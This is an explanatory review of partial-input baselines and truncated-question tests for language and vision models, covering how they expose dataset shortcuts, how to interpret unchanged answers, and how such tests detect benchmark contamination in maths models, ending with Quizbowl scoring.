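Researchers usually test a dataset with a partial-input baseline, a new model trained and tested on only one part of the input. This test is cruder than any of these ablations. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran such baselines on five reading comprehension benchmarks. For the passage-only baseline, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers.

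| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing preposition | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's books, missing name | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Kaushik and Lipton found that on Who-did-What, where each question has 3.5 candidate answers on average, a model that wasn't given the question kept 78% of the full model's accuracy. When the missing word was a preposition, the network they tested did better without the passage. The results on SQuAD were very different, and they concluded that its designers had built it unusually carefully.

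Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, object to that kind of conclusion. A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a dataset can be solved in an unintended way, but a low score shows only that this model found no shortcut in this part of the input. There may still be a shortcut that needs both parts.

They prove the point with an artificial version of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They added one code word to each first sentence (the premise) and one to each second sentence (the hypothesis), and let the pair of code words determine the label:

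| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | implies | neither | contradicts |
| C in premise | contradicts | implies | neither |
| E in premise | neither | contradicts | implies |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a code word alone gives no information about the label, and both partial-input baselines can stay at chance. A model that receives both sentences can reach 100% accuracy from the code words without understanding either sentence.

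Real datasets have milder versions of this. On the original SNLI, a BERT model scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6%. They describe this as solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which is the net gain of 4.5 points divided by that model's 29.9% error rate. They regard the extra noun as useless to people. That is true in some of their examples, but in another the noun "train" gives some support to the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, so not all of the gain comes from a shortcut.

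SQuAD passed Kaushik and Lipton's tests, yet Sugawara and colleagues' model still reached 61.2 F1 on it after they replaced every word with labels such as "noun27". Words shared by the question and the passage still had matching labels, and matching them was often enough to find the answer. Tests that give a model only the question or only the passage cannot detect this.

The result of a partial-input baseline also depends on whether the tester only prompts the model or trains it on the partial inputs. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. It scored 23% with ordinary prompting and 41% after training on options without questions. They repeated the test on GoldenSwag, a version of the HellaSwag benchmark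 that other researchers had cleaned up because models could often solve HellaSwag from the options alone. GoldenSwag was harder than HellaSwag for models that were only prompted, but a trained model scored 93% on it without the questions, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

Chandak and colleagues treat such scores as lower bounds on how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. They add that a language model does not necessarily use these shortcuts when it also has the question. The 41% score is evidence about MMLU-Pro, but it provides little evidence of how Qwen3-4B normally answers the benchmark's questions.

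### The model does not use the words

The claim that a model did not use the removed words is about how one network processes the complete question. An unchanged answer supports this claim only if we assume that removing words the model had used would have changed the answer. That assumption can fail in at least four ways.

#### The missing words were predictable

The rest of the question may determine the missing words, or it may determine the answer without them. These invented questions, with the removed words in brackets, show that the two properties are independent.

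| Question | Guessable? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| In what year did people first land on the [Moon]? | yes | yes |
| What colour is the car next to the [hydrant]? (two cars in the photo) | no | yes |
| How many wheels does the bicycle [have]? | yes | no |
| What colour is the car outside the [bank]? (one car in the photo) | no | no |

A model could depend on "Moon" whenever the word is present and still answer "1969" without it. If most training questions that begin this way end in "Moon", the model may have learned to associate the opening with the answer, without explicitly predicting the missing word.

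Language models that write out their reasoning sometimes guess a missing question before answering, which is hardly ignoring questions. Balepur and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models that were given only the answer options of ARC questions. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. No guess reproduced the original word for word, although Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data.

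Images contain far more redundancy than short questions do. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the ImageNet photographs with a constant colour and trained a new classifier on the result. Its accuracy was 63.53%, compared with 76.68% with intact photographs. They note that when accuracy survives a deletion, either the deleted parts carried no information that the model could use or the same information was available elsewhere, but the score doesn't show which.

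#### The answer was a common one

Two answers can also match because the model gives that answer to most questions of the kind. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing the judgements of two people:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = Σₐ p(a) q(a)

A is the agreement rate, p(a) is the share of full questions that the model answers with a, and q(a) is the share of fragments that it answers with a. E is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers had these frequencies but were otherwise independent. Kappa is 0 when A equals E and 1 when every answer matches.

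In an invented example with 100 yes/no questions, the model answers "yes" to 70 full questions and 90 half-questions, and its two answers match for 72 questions. Then E = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and κ = (0.72 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.18. In a second invented example, with 100 questions that have varied answers, only 40 answers match but E is 0.02, so κ is higher, at 0.39, even though the agreement rate is much lower.

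| | Yes/no questions | Other questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Expected agreement E | 66% | 2% | 17% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

In the last column, kappa for all 200 questions together is misleading because it is higher than for either type alone. Across the whole set, a "yes" or "no" answer to half a question is far more likely to match the answer to the full question than chance would suggest, because the model has recognised a yes/no question, usually from its first word. Testers should therefore compute kappa separately for each type of question.

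Kappa also ignores the image or passage. If a photograph is dominated by a kite, "kite" may be the model's answer to almost anything about it, even if "kite" is rare overall. A better floor is the model's own answer to the empty question about the same image. Write A∅ for the share of questions on which that answer matches the answer to the full question, and R for the agreement between two runs on the full question, which is 1 for a classifier that always repeats itself. The corrected score is

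(A − A∅) / (R − A∅)

If agreement were 40% on half-questions, 25% on empty ones and 95% between repeated runs, the score would be 15/70, or about 0.21. The first half of the question would then provide about a fifth of the agreement that the whole question adds over an empty one.

#### The fragment was unlike anything in training

Unfamiliar input is mainly a reason to distrust changed answers. In the experiment by Hooker and colleagues, the classifier trained on intact photographs scored 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were missing, while the one newly trained on such altered images scored 63.53%. Missing information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 points that the original classifier lost. It lost the rest because the images were unfamiliar.

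Hase and colleagues found related effects in text. They removed the same random words in five different ways and measured how accurate the models remained. For RoBERTa on a sentiment dataset, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and preventing the network from attending to them, even though both methods removed the same information. Training on fragments as well as complete texts improved accuracy on fragments by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between the methods.

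Unfamiliar fragments can also produce unchanged answers, especially when a search selects them. Hase and colleagues tried many random subsets of 5% to 50% of the words in each SNLI example and recorded the one that best preserved the model's confidence. For ordinary BERT models, confidence in the original answer was on average 1.5 points higher with the subset than with the full text. For models that had also trained on fragments, it was 15.4 points lower with the subset. This fits the overconfidence explanation of input reduction, but the effect was much weaker on the other datasets.

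Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, it is impossible to tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model the cause is clear, because someone removed the words and the output changed. They treat how the model would have responded if the fragment were familiar as a question about a different model. They object instead that the initial random weights influence the output for a strange fragment, so they recommend training a model on fragments from the start and studying that one.

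In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace one part of the input with the same part of a randomly chosen example and count how often the answer changes. This avoids fragments because each part is still a normal text or image, although the combination is odd. In two visual question answering models, swapping the question changed the answer about 89% of the time, and swapping the image changed it about 64% of the time.

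These figures suggest that the models attend more to text than to images, although Elazar and colleagues write the opposite. The comparison slightly understates the models' use of images, because in a hand check of 25 examples with a new image, "no" was still the right answer in four, whereas a new question always required a different response. Even so, about a tenth of the answers stayed the same when the entire question was replaced.

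#### The words matter on other questions

An agreement rate is an average, so even a high rate doesn't show that a model ignores the deleted words. If 90% of a model's answers stay the same without the last two words of the question, the model rarely needs those words, but it still uses them in the other 10% of cases, which may be exactly the ones where they matter.

A partial-input baseline that scores well on SNLI from the hypothesis alone also does not show that models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether they do. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI with one sentence and 91% with both. They then picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed.

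One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted this by placing the girl in a lush green field. The new premise placed her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would wrongly keep its old answer.

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 300 such examples for SNLI and 300 for a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The full model correctly labelled about 73% of the new SNLI examples and about 75% of the others. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24.3%, well below guessing, because it tended to keep the old label.

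The paper describes the full model's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the correct label changed from "neither" to "implies", not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The 73% accuracy on the new examples is also well below the 91% on ordinary test questions, so the hypothesis alone probably still influenced some answers. Some of the gap may also come from disputable labels, since the two people who labelled the new examples did not always agree (κ = 0.78).

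Whether models ignore part of the input seems to depend on the dataset. In their replacement test, Elazar and colleagues found that a new premise changed the answers of models trained on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, at least 97% of the time. For models trained on MNLI, a much larger set, the figure ranged from 47% to 82%. Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion therefore does not extend to MNLI, but it would be just as wrong to assume that models ignore part of the input on every dataset with a strong partial-input baseline.

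Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the premise. Elazar and colleagues compared a T5-large model trained on MNLI with one trained on MNLI plus extra examples that paired a hypothesis with an unrelated premise. Both scored 89.3% on the normal test, but replacing the premise changed 71.5% of the first model's answers and 99.7% of the second's. Showing GPT-3 more worked examples made it more accurate on MNLI, but the share of its answers that changed with the premise fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

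A task in Kaushik and Lipton's study gives the simplest evidence that a model may not use an available shortcut. On one set of artificial stories, a network that received no meaningful question scored 60%, while the same kind of network with the real questions scored 39%. The second network could have gained 21 points by ignoring the question, but it did not learn to do so during training.

### The model does not understand the question

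This conclusion requires evidence that the model fails to use some words, that those words change the right answer, and that the failure comes from a lack of understanding rather than, say, unfamiliar phrasing. An unchanged answer to a fragment does not establish the second or third point, since a person who hears only "What is the capital of France, and" can also answer "Paris".

Answering from part of the input can require some of the skill the test is meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 samples of reasoning from models given only the answer options of ARC questions. The models guessed the question, recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options and looked for properties the options shared. Some reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow reasoning was more common when the model got the answer wrong.

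In one of the shallow successes, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the answer options for a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model correctly picked the engine as the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Its original answer had nothing to do with chemistry, but this doesn't show how the model would have reasoned if it had seen the question.

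*BenchMarker* (2026), which describes tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models given the complete question were much more accurate on items they could also answer from the options alone. Accuracy was slightly lower on items where the tools had identified an actual shortcut in the options than on other items. Grouping together all the items that models answered correctly without the question would hide that difference.

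A changed answer does not prove that a model understands the question, either. A model that checks only whether two sentences share words would do very well in the replacement test of Elazar and colleagues, because randomly paired sentences share few words. Srikanth and Rudinger describe responding to every part of the question as necessary for understanding it, but they do not try to define what would be sufficient.

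### Controls that separate the explanations

Five controls would make most of these results easier to interpret. Each addresses a different explanation for an unchanged answer:

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Give the model an empty question | The image, passage or options already produced the answer |
| Delete random words, leaving the same number | Almost any fragment of that length would have kept the answer |
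| Give people the same fragment | The fragment still contains enough for a reader to answer |
| Train a new model on fragments | The fragments contain usable information that the original model missed |
| Pair questions whose last word changes the right answer | The model uses that word when it is present |

A number of methods for finding the important parts of an input have done no better than random choice. Hooker and colleagues used several popular techniques to find the most important pixels in a photograph, deleted those pixels and retrained the classifier. The basic techniques lowered accuracy no more than deleting random pixels did. Hase and colleagues compared eight ways of finding the words that matter most in a text, and only one consistently beat trying random subsets and keeping the best. A claim that a model needs particular words therefore means little unless deleting them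 does more damage than deleting the same number of random words.

Retraining tests the dataset, so it should not replace tests of the original model. Researchers are also still finding biases in the method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure of Hooker and colleagues is persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

Paired questions are the most direct test of whether a model uses a word, because both questions are complete and normal. For example, a photograph of a dog with a red collar and a blue bowl could be paired with the questions "What colour is the dog's collar?" and "What colour is the dog's bowl?" A model that ignores the last word must give the same answer to both, so it can get at most one question in each pair right and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Srikanth and Rudinger used a similar design when they rewrote premises, but they changed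 the context and kept the final sentence. A version for truncation tests would keep the image and change only the end of the question.

Such pairs also show that an agreement rate is weak evidence of whether a model uses the whole question. Without the last word, both questions become "What colour is the dog's". The model gives this fragment a single answer, say "red". If it answers both complete questions correctly, "red" matches one of those answers and not the other. Over a whole set of such pairs, a model that uses the last word every time could therefore have an agreement rate of 50%, which is higher than any of the 2016 models reached at the halfway mark.

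## Truncated benchmark questions as a test for memorised data

Some truncated questions lack information that no reader could infer, such as a number needed for a calculation. A model that still answers correctly has either guessed or got the missing information elsewhere, most likely from its training data. Researchers therefore also use truncated questions to look for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated benchmark partly measures memory, and outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly because few developers publish their training data.

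### Completing the problem and answering it

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues cut maths problems to the first 80%, 60% or 40% of their length and let language models continue the text. They took two measures from each continuation:

- The **partial-prompt completion rate** measures how closely the continuation reproduces the rest of the problem.
- The **partial-prompt answer accuracy** is the share of truncated problems for which the continuation contains the correct final answer.

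They scored completion in two ways. Exact match counts only continuations identical to the rest of the question. ROUGE-L gives partial credit, based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If both texts have n words and that series has m, ROUGE-L is m/n.

One of their examples comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The task is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. For example, 2²⁴ equals 4096² and 256³, so 2 and 3 both count. A value of n works exactly when it divides 24, which has eight divisors including 1, so the answer is 7.

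Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", worked through the problem and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B turned the same opening into a multiple-choice question about divisors and answered 16.

Nothing in the opening suggests perfect powers or the number 24, so the Qwen model had almost certainly memorised the question. It may not have memorised the answer, because it could have filled in the missing text and then solved the problem. The models that Balepur and colleagues studied similarly guessed questions and then answered them.

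The example also shows a weakness of ROUGE-L. If the model had written 2³⁶ instead of 2²⁴, eight of the nine words would still have matched, for a score of 0.89, but the new problem would have had a different answer.

Another example is better evidence of a memorised answer. A problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, asks how many triples of whole numbers satisfy two equations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the opening without either equation. It reproduced both equations, wrote a program to search for the triples, and gave "601" as the program's output. This is the correct answer, but the model could not run the program.

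### Completion rates on older and newer problems

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on six benchmarks. These are the exact-match rates for two of their models, by the share of the problem that the model received:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% | 60% | 40% | Llama3.1-8B, 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
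| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows are the closest comparison, because they cover successive years of one contest with 30 problems each. Given the complete problems, the Qwen model solved four from 2024 and five from 2025. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest of six problems from 2024 but none from 2025. The 2025 problems came out after the model was trained. A general ability to predict how maths problems end would have helped with both years.

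The test is less clear when the models are given 80% of the problem. The Qwen model completed five of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although neither could have learned them in training.

### Accuracy on truncated problems

Wu and colleagues also highlight answer accuracy when the models saw only the first 60% of each problem, which was 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This comparison is misleading because Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same conditions, so it could hardly have done well on the fragments, whatever it had memorised. The instruction-tuned version of Llama, which was trained further to follow requests, is a fairer comparison.

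| Model | Full problem | 80% | 60% | 40% | Retained accuracy at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 53.8% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 18.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 50.0% | 31.2% | 15.2% | 43% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 150% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% | 34% |

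Qwen2.5-Math-7B still stands out, retaining 74% of its accuracy, while the instruction-tuned Llama retains 34%. The other three Qwen models are much closer to Llama, at 38% to 46%. Every model must retain some accuracy because the missing endings were predictable or unnecessary, and some through luck, since the scoring checks only the final answer. Without an empty-question baseline, it is unclear how much.

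The format of the fragment also affects the score. The scores above come from plain text. When Wu and colleagues put the fragments in a chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a user's message, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on full problems and 20.2% on problems cut at the 60% mark. It kept 40% of its accuracy, compared with 74% in plain text, even though its training data was the same. The drop was probably larger because the template led the model to reply to the fragment instead of continuing it.

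Completion and accuracy measure different things, even when their values are close. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. If it had solved the problems it completed at its usual rate of 72%, they would have accounted for only about 39 of those 53.6 percentage points. Either those problems were unusually easy for it, perhaps because it knew their solutions too, or it also solved many problems whose endings it did not reproduce exactly.

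### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

These results are relevant to a puzzling finding about how models learn mathematics. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards the correct attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse.

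Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped the Qwen model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement on them. But the problems were also hard, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the training largely taught the model to cope with the chat template. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 21.6 points lower with the template than without it, almost exactly the amount it gained from training with random rewards.

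Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains to a bias in the training algorithm that amplifies a model's existing tendencies, such as writing solutions as computer code. But some of their results fit the contamination explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, whereas rewards not based on correct answers changed scores on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's output. However, they also say that both models it derives from show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the counterexample. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open. Shao and colleagues now recommend random-reward runs as a control in studies of new training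 methods.

### How often the test flags unseen problems

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often models complete problems they cannot have memorised. The audit tested seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500 and the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. AIME 2026 took place after all seven models were released, so any completion there is a false positive. Three of the models could have seen AIME 2025.

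Anand flagged a problem as possibly memorised if the ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75. The share of flagged MATH-500 problems depended strongly on how many words were missing. These are the results for two of the models at a 60% prefix:

| Words left to complete | Number of problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.3% |
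| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% |

Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of flags came from problems with eight words or fewer to complete. Those flags may still be correct, because long passages are also harder to recall. A model that recalled each next word with 98% probability would reproduce eight words 85% of the time and 25 words only 60%.

The AIME problems provide firmer evidence. Given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly. Given 80%, models did so in 8.6% of the 420 model-problem pairs, and in 6.2% of the pairs from AIME 2026 alone. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m + n", which can be all that remains after an 80% prefix. The ROUGE-L threshold produced more false positives than exact matching, 2.1% at a 60% prefix and 13.1% at 80%.

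Anand's statistical interval for exact matches at the shorter prefixes puts the true error rate below 0.9%. The interval treats all 420 results as independent, but an ending that one model can predict is probably predictable for others. If only the 60 problems are counted as independent, finding no errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. That is still far below the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a result Anand considers consistent with the audit.

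Anand registered four predictions before the main experiment. Three held, including that short remainders would be flagged more often. The failed prediction concerned stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in one public training corpus. Anand expected at least 30% of the flags to disappear once each continuation was compared with the endings of other problems of similar length, but only 21% did. Most predictable endings therefore seem to follow from the particular problem, for example when the last words repeat a quantity defined in the opening.

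If an ending follows from the problem itself, models from other families should be able to predict it too. Anand therefore kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score for models from other families was below 0.5. With the first 60% of each problem shown, this reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The comparison discards genuine cases of memorisation if several families have memorised the same well-known problem, so 11.4% may be too low.

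### Memorised problems that the test misses

The opposite error, missing data that a model has memorised, is harder to measure because it requires knowing what the model has memorised. Anand tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on a stronger model's output. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly for only 2.6% of questions, compared with 54.6% for the original model. Anand suggests that such a model may still benefit from contamination after losing the ability to recite the text, but does not claim to have proved this.

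Results that Wu and colleagues give for the newer Qwen3 models point the same way. They tested each model in its base version and in its final version, which has had further training to act as an assistant:

| Model | Remainders reproduced from 60%, base | Final | Full problems solved, base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 5.2% | 68.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 5.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
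| Qwen3-14B | 43.6% | 7.4% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The final version of the 14B model solved as many full problems as its base version but, when given truncated problems, reproduced the missing text for only about a sixth as many. A tester with access only to the final version could easily conclude that the model had seen few of the problems.

*KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a set of Korean exam questions with images, gave three frontier models the first 35% of a question, along with its image, and asked them to write the rest. The models usually did not try to continue the question faithfully. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation, which is fair, but the test reveals little about whether a model can recite a question if the model does not try to.

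Anand also checked whether problems known to appear in training data were flagged more often. Olmo 3's training data is public but not searchable, so Anand searched its predecessor's data for 15-word passages from MATH-500 and found passages from 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Olmo 3 completed 1 of the 28 problems with passages in general web text well enough to be flagged, compared with 16 of the 163 with no passage in either of the collections searched. Its flags therefore seem to reflect predictable endings more than memory, although Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark problems from part of its training data.

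Anand's recommendations address both kinds of error. Testers should use prefixes of at most 60%, prefer exact matches to a ROUGE-L threshold, and run the same test on recent problems in a similar style and on models from other families. They should also report results by the number of missing words or require at least 15 missing words. At a 60% prefix, that minimum would exclude 340 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A negative result is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

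### Memory as an explanation for early answers

Contamination may also cause an answer to settle before the end of a question. It probably doesn't explain the 2016 results, because Agrawal and colleagues tested models on questions separate from the training set. But a language model may have been trained on a public benchmark question and its solution, as with the LeetCode problems, and the first few words can be enough for it to recall both.

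If a model answers a truncated question from memory, its answer is little evidence of how it treats the later words when it has them. Suppose a tester changes 2²⁴ to 2³⁶ in the problem about perfect powers, which changes the answer from 7 to 8. The first 40% of the problem stays the same, so a model that sees only that part and recalls the old ending will still answer 7. Given the complete new problem, the same model might use the new number and answer 8, or ignore it and answer 7. The tester can distinguish these cases by giving the model the complete changed problem, but not by truncating it.

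*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled version of this test. The researchers trained models on texts that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The contaminated models lost their advantage over uncontaminated ones when the researchers changed the numbers in the problems, and also when they kept the numbers but reworded the text. These models had therefore memorised particular wordings and had not become better at mathematics.

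### Cutting the reasoning instead of the question

A model can also learn a benchmark from reworded copies, either because a developer wants to hide the contamination or because websites discuss the problems in other words. Such a model may have memorised the answers but be unable to recite the original questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this case, the "Zero-CoT Probe". The test cuts out the chain of thought (CoT), which is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but leaves the question whole.

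Lan and colleagues reason that a model without room to calculate will solve few hard problems unless it already knows the answers. Their method has three steps:

1. They had a language model rewrite each problem with a new story and new numbers of similar size, so that the method of solution stayed the same.
2. They forced the tested model to answer at once, by starting its reply with "The final answer is" or, for commercial models, by instructing it to give nothing else.
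3. They compared its results on the original problems with those on the rewritten ones.

In one original problem, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages on average. The rewritten version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270. A model that can calculate the answer in one step should do about equally well on both versions, whereas a model that has memorised "160" should do better on the original.

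Lan and colleagues tried this on problems that two models were known to have seen in training, from MATH and the school-level set GSM8K, and on GSM1K, a similar set that appeared later. They also reworded the known problems without changing the numbers. These are the accuracies without reasoning:

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
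| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (seen) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

New numbers lowered accuracy on the problems the models had seen but made little difference on the others. When Qwen2.5-Math was allowed to reason, it scored about 96% on both versions of the GSM8K problems, so its reasoning hid the effect of memory. The GSM1K rows also help rule out the possibility that the new numbers made the sums harder.

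On MATH, more than half of the advantage from having seen a problem remained after rewording, unlike in the experiment with copies of the MATH test set. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two studies used different models and only one of them allowed reasoning. Rewording weakened partial-prompt completion more. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH problem and 16 attempts to finish it. The model produced at least one correct answer for 38.6% of problems in their original wording and 19.1% after rewording.

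To summarise the gap between original and rewritten problems, they calculate a score from its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large without contamination:

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), C = B / (B + 1)

This applies when p is below about 0.37, and otherwise C is 0.5. With p = 0.05, C is 0.71. If the model was as likely as not to be contaminated before the test, C is an upper limit on the probability that it is contaminated. Lan and colleagues say that C also measures how severe the contamination is, but C depends heavily on the number of problems. In one of their tests, a ten-point gap in accuracy gave a C of 0.58 with 50 problems and 1.00 with 1,000.

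They then trained two models on paraphrases of half the problems in a benchmark and tested them on the original wording. The models scored close to 1 on that half and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the other half.

Finally, Lan and colleagues tested commercial models, for which they could measure only the answers. GPT-4o solved 38.0% of the original MATH-500 problems without reasoning and 32.9% of the rewritten ones, for a score of 0.98. The later GPT-5.1 solved 39.6% and 37.6%, for a score of 0.55. They do not conclude that GPT-5.1's training data was clean, because Qwen2.5-Math also looked almost clean on MATH-500 when judged by its answers alone. It solved 34.0% of the original problems and 32.4% of the rewritten ones, for a score of 0.52, but the probabilities it assigned to the correct answers gave a score above 0.998.

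## When a missing part of the question should change the response

Answering before a question ends is sometimes right, and Quizbowl, a quiz played at American schools and universities, rewards it. A moderator reads out a question of several sentences, and a player who knows the answer may interrupt at any word. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quizbowl* that this format is a better way to compare players, human or machine, than ordinary question answering.

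The format works because the clues run from obscure to easy. A question about *The Magic Flute* opens with the part its librettist played at the premiere and ends by mentioning Mozart and an enchanted woodwind instrument. The writers make sure even the first sentence fits only one answer, so a player who knows enough about the opera can interrupt there and identify it.

### Scoring the moment of an answer

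A correct interruption earns 10 points. An incorrect one loses 5 points and the right to answer again, so the opponent can wait for the easy clues and collect 10. If the opponent is sure to do so, an interruption that is right with probability p gains an average of 10p − 15(1 − p) points on the opponent, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. In 3.9 million recorded plays on a practice website, the average player interrupted after 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time.

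Rodriguez and colleagues divide the task between two programs. A guesser produces its best answer after every word, and a buzzer decides when to give it. Rodriguez and colleagues place the best moment to answer at the first word from which the guess is correct and stays correct. They don't use the first correct guess because a guess can be correct by accident and then change, as "bathroom" did in the light fixture example. The best moment is thus the convergence point, with the added condition that the settled answer is right.

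They also give more credit for earlier answers. The weight of a correct answer at point t is

π(t) = 1 − N_t / N

where N is the number of recorded plays and N_t is the number in which the player had answered correctly by that point. The weight is thus the chance that an average player has not yet got there. The curve that the paper fits to these records gives 0 at the start of a question and a negative value at the end, so it seems to lack a constant of 1. With the constant restored, a correct answer is worth 1 at the start, 0.79 halfway through and 0.39 at the end.

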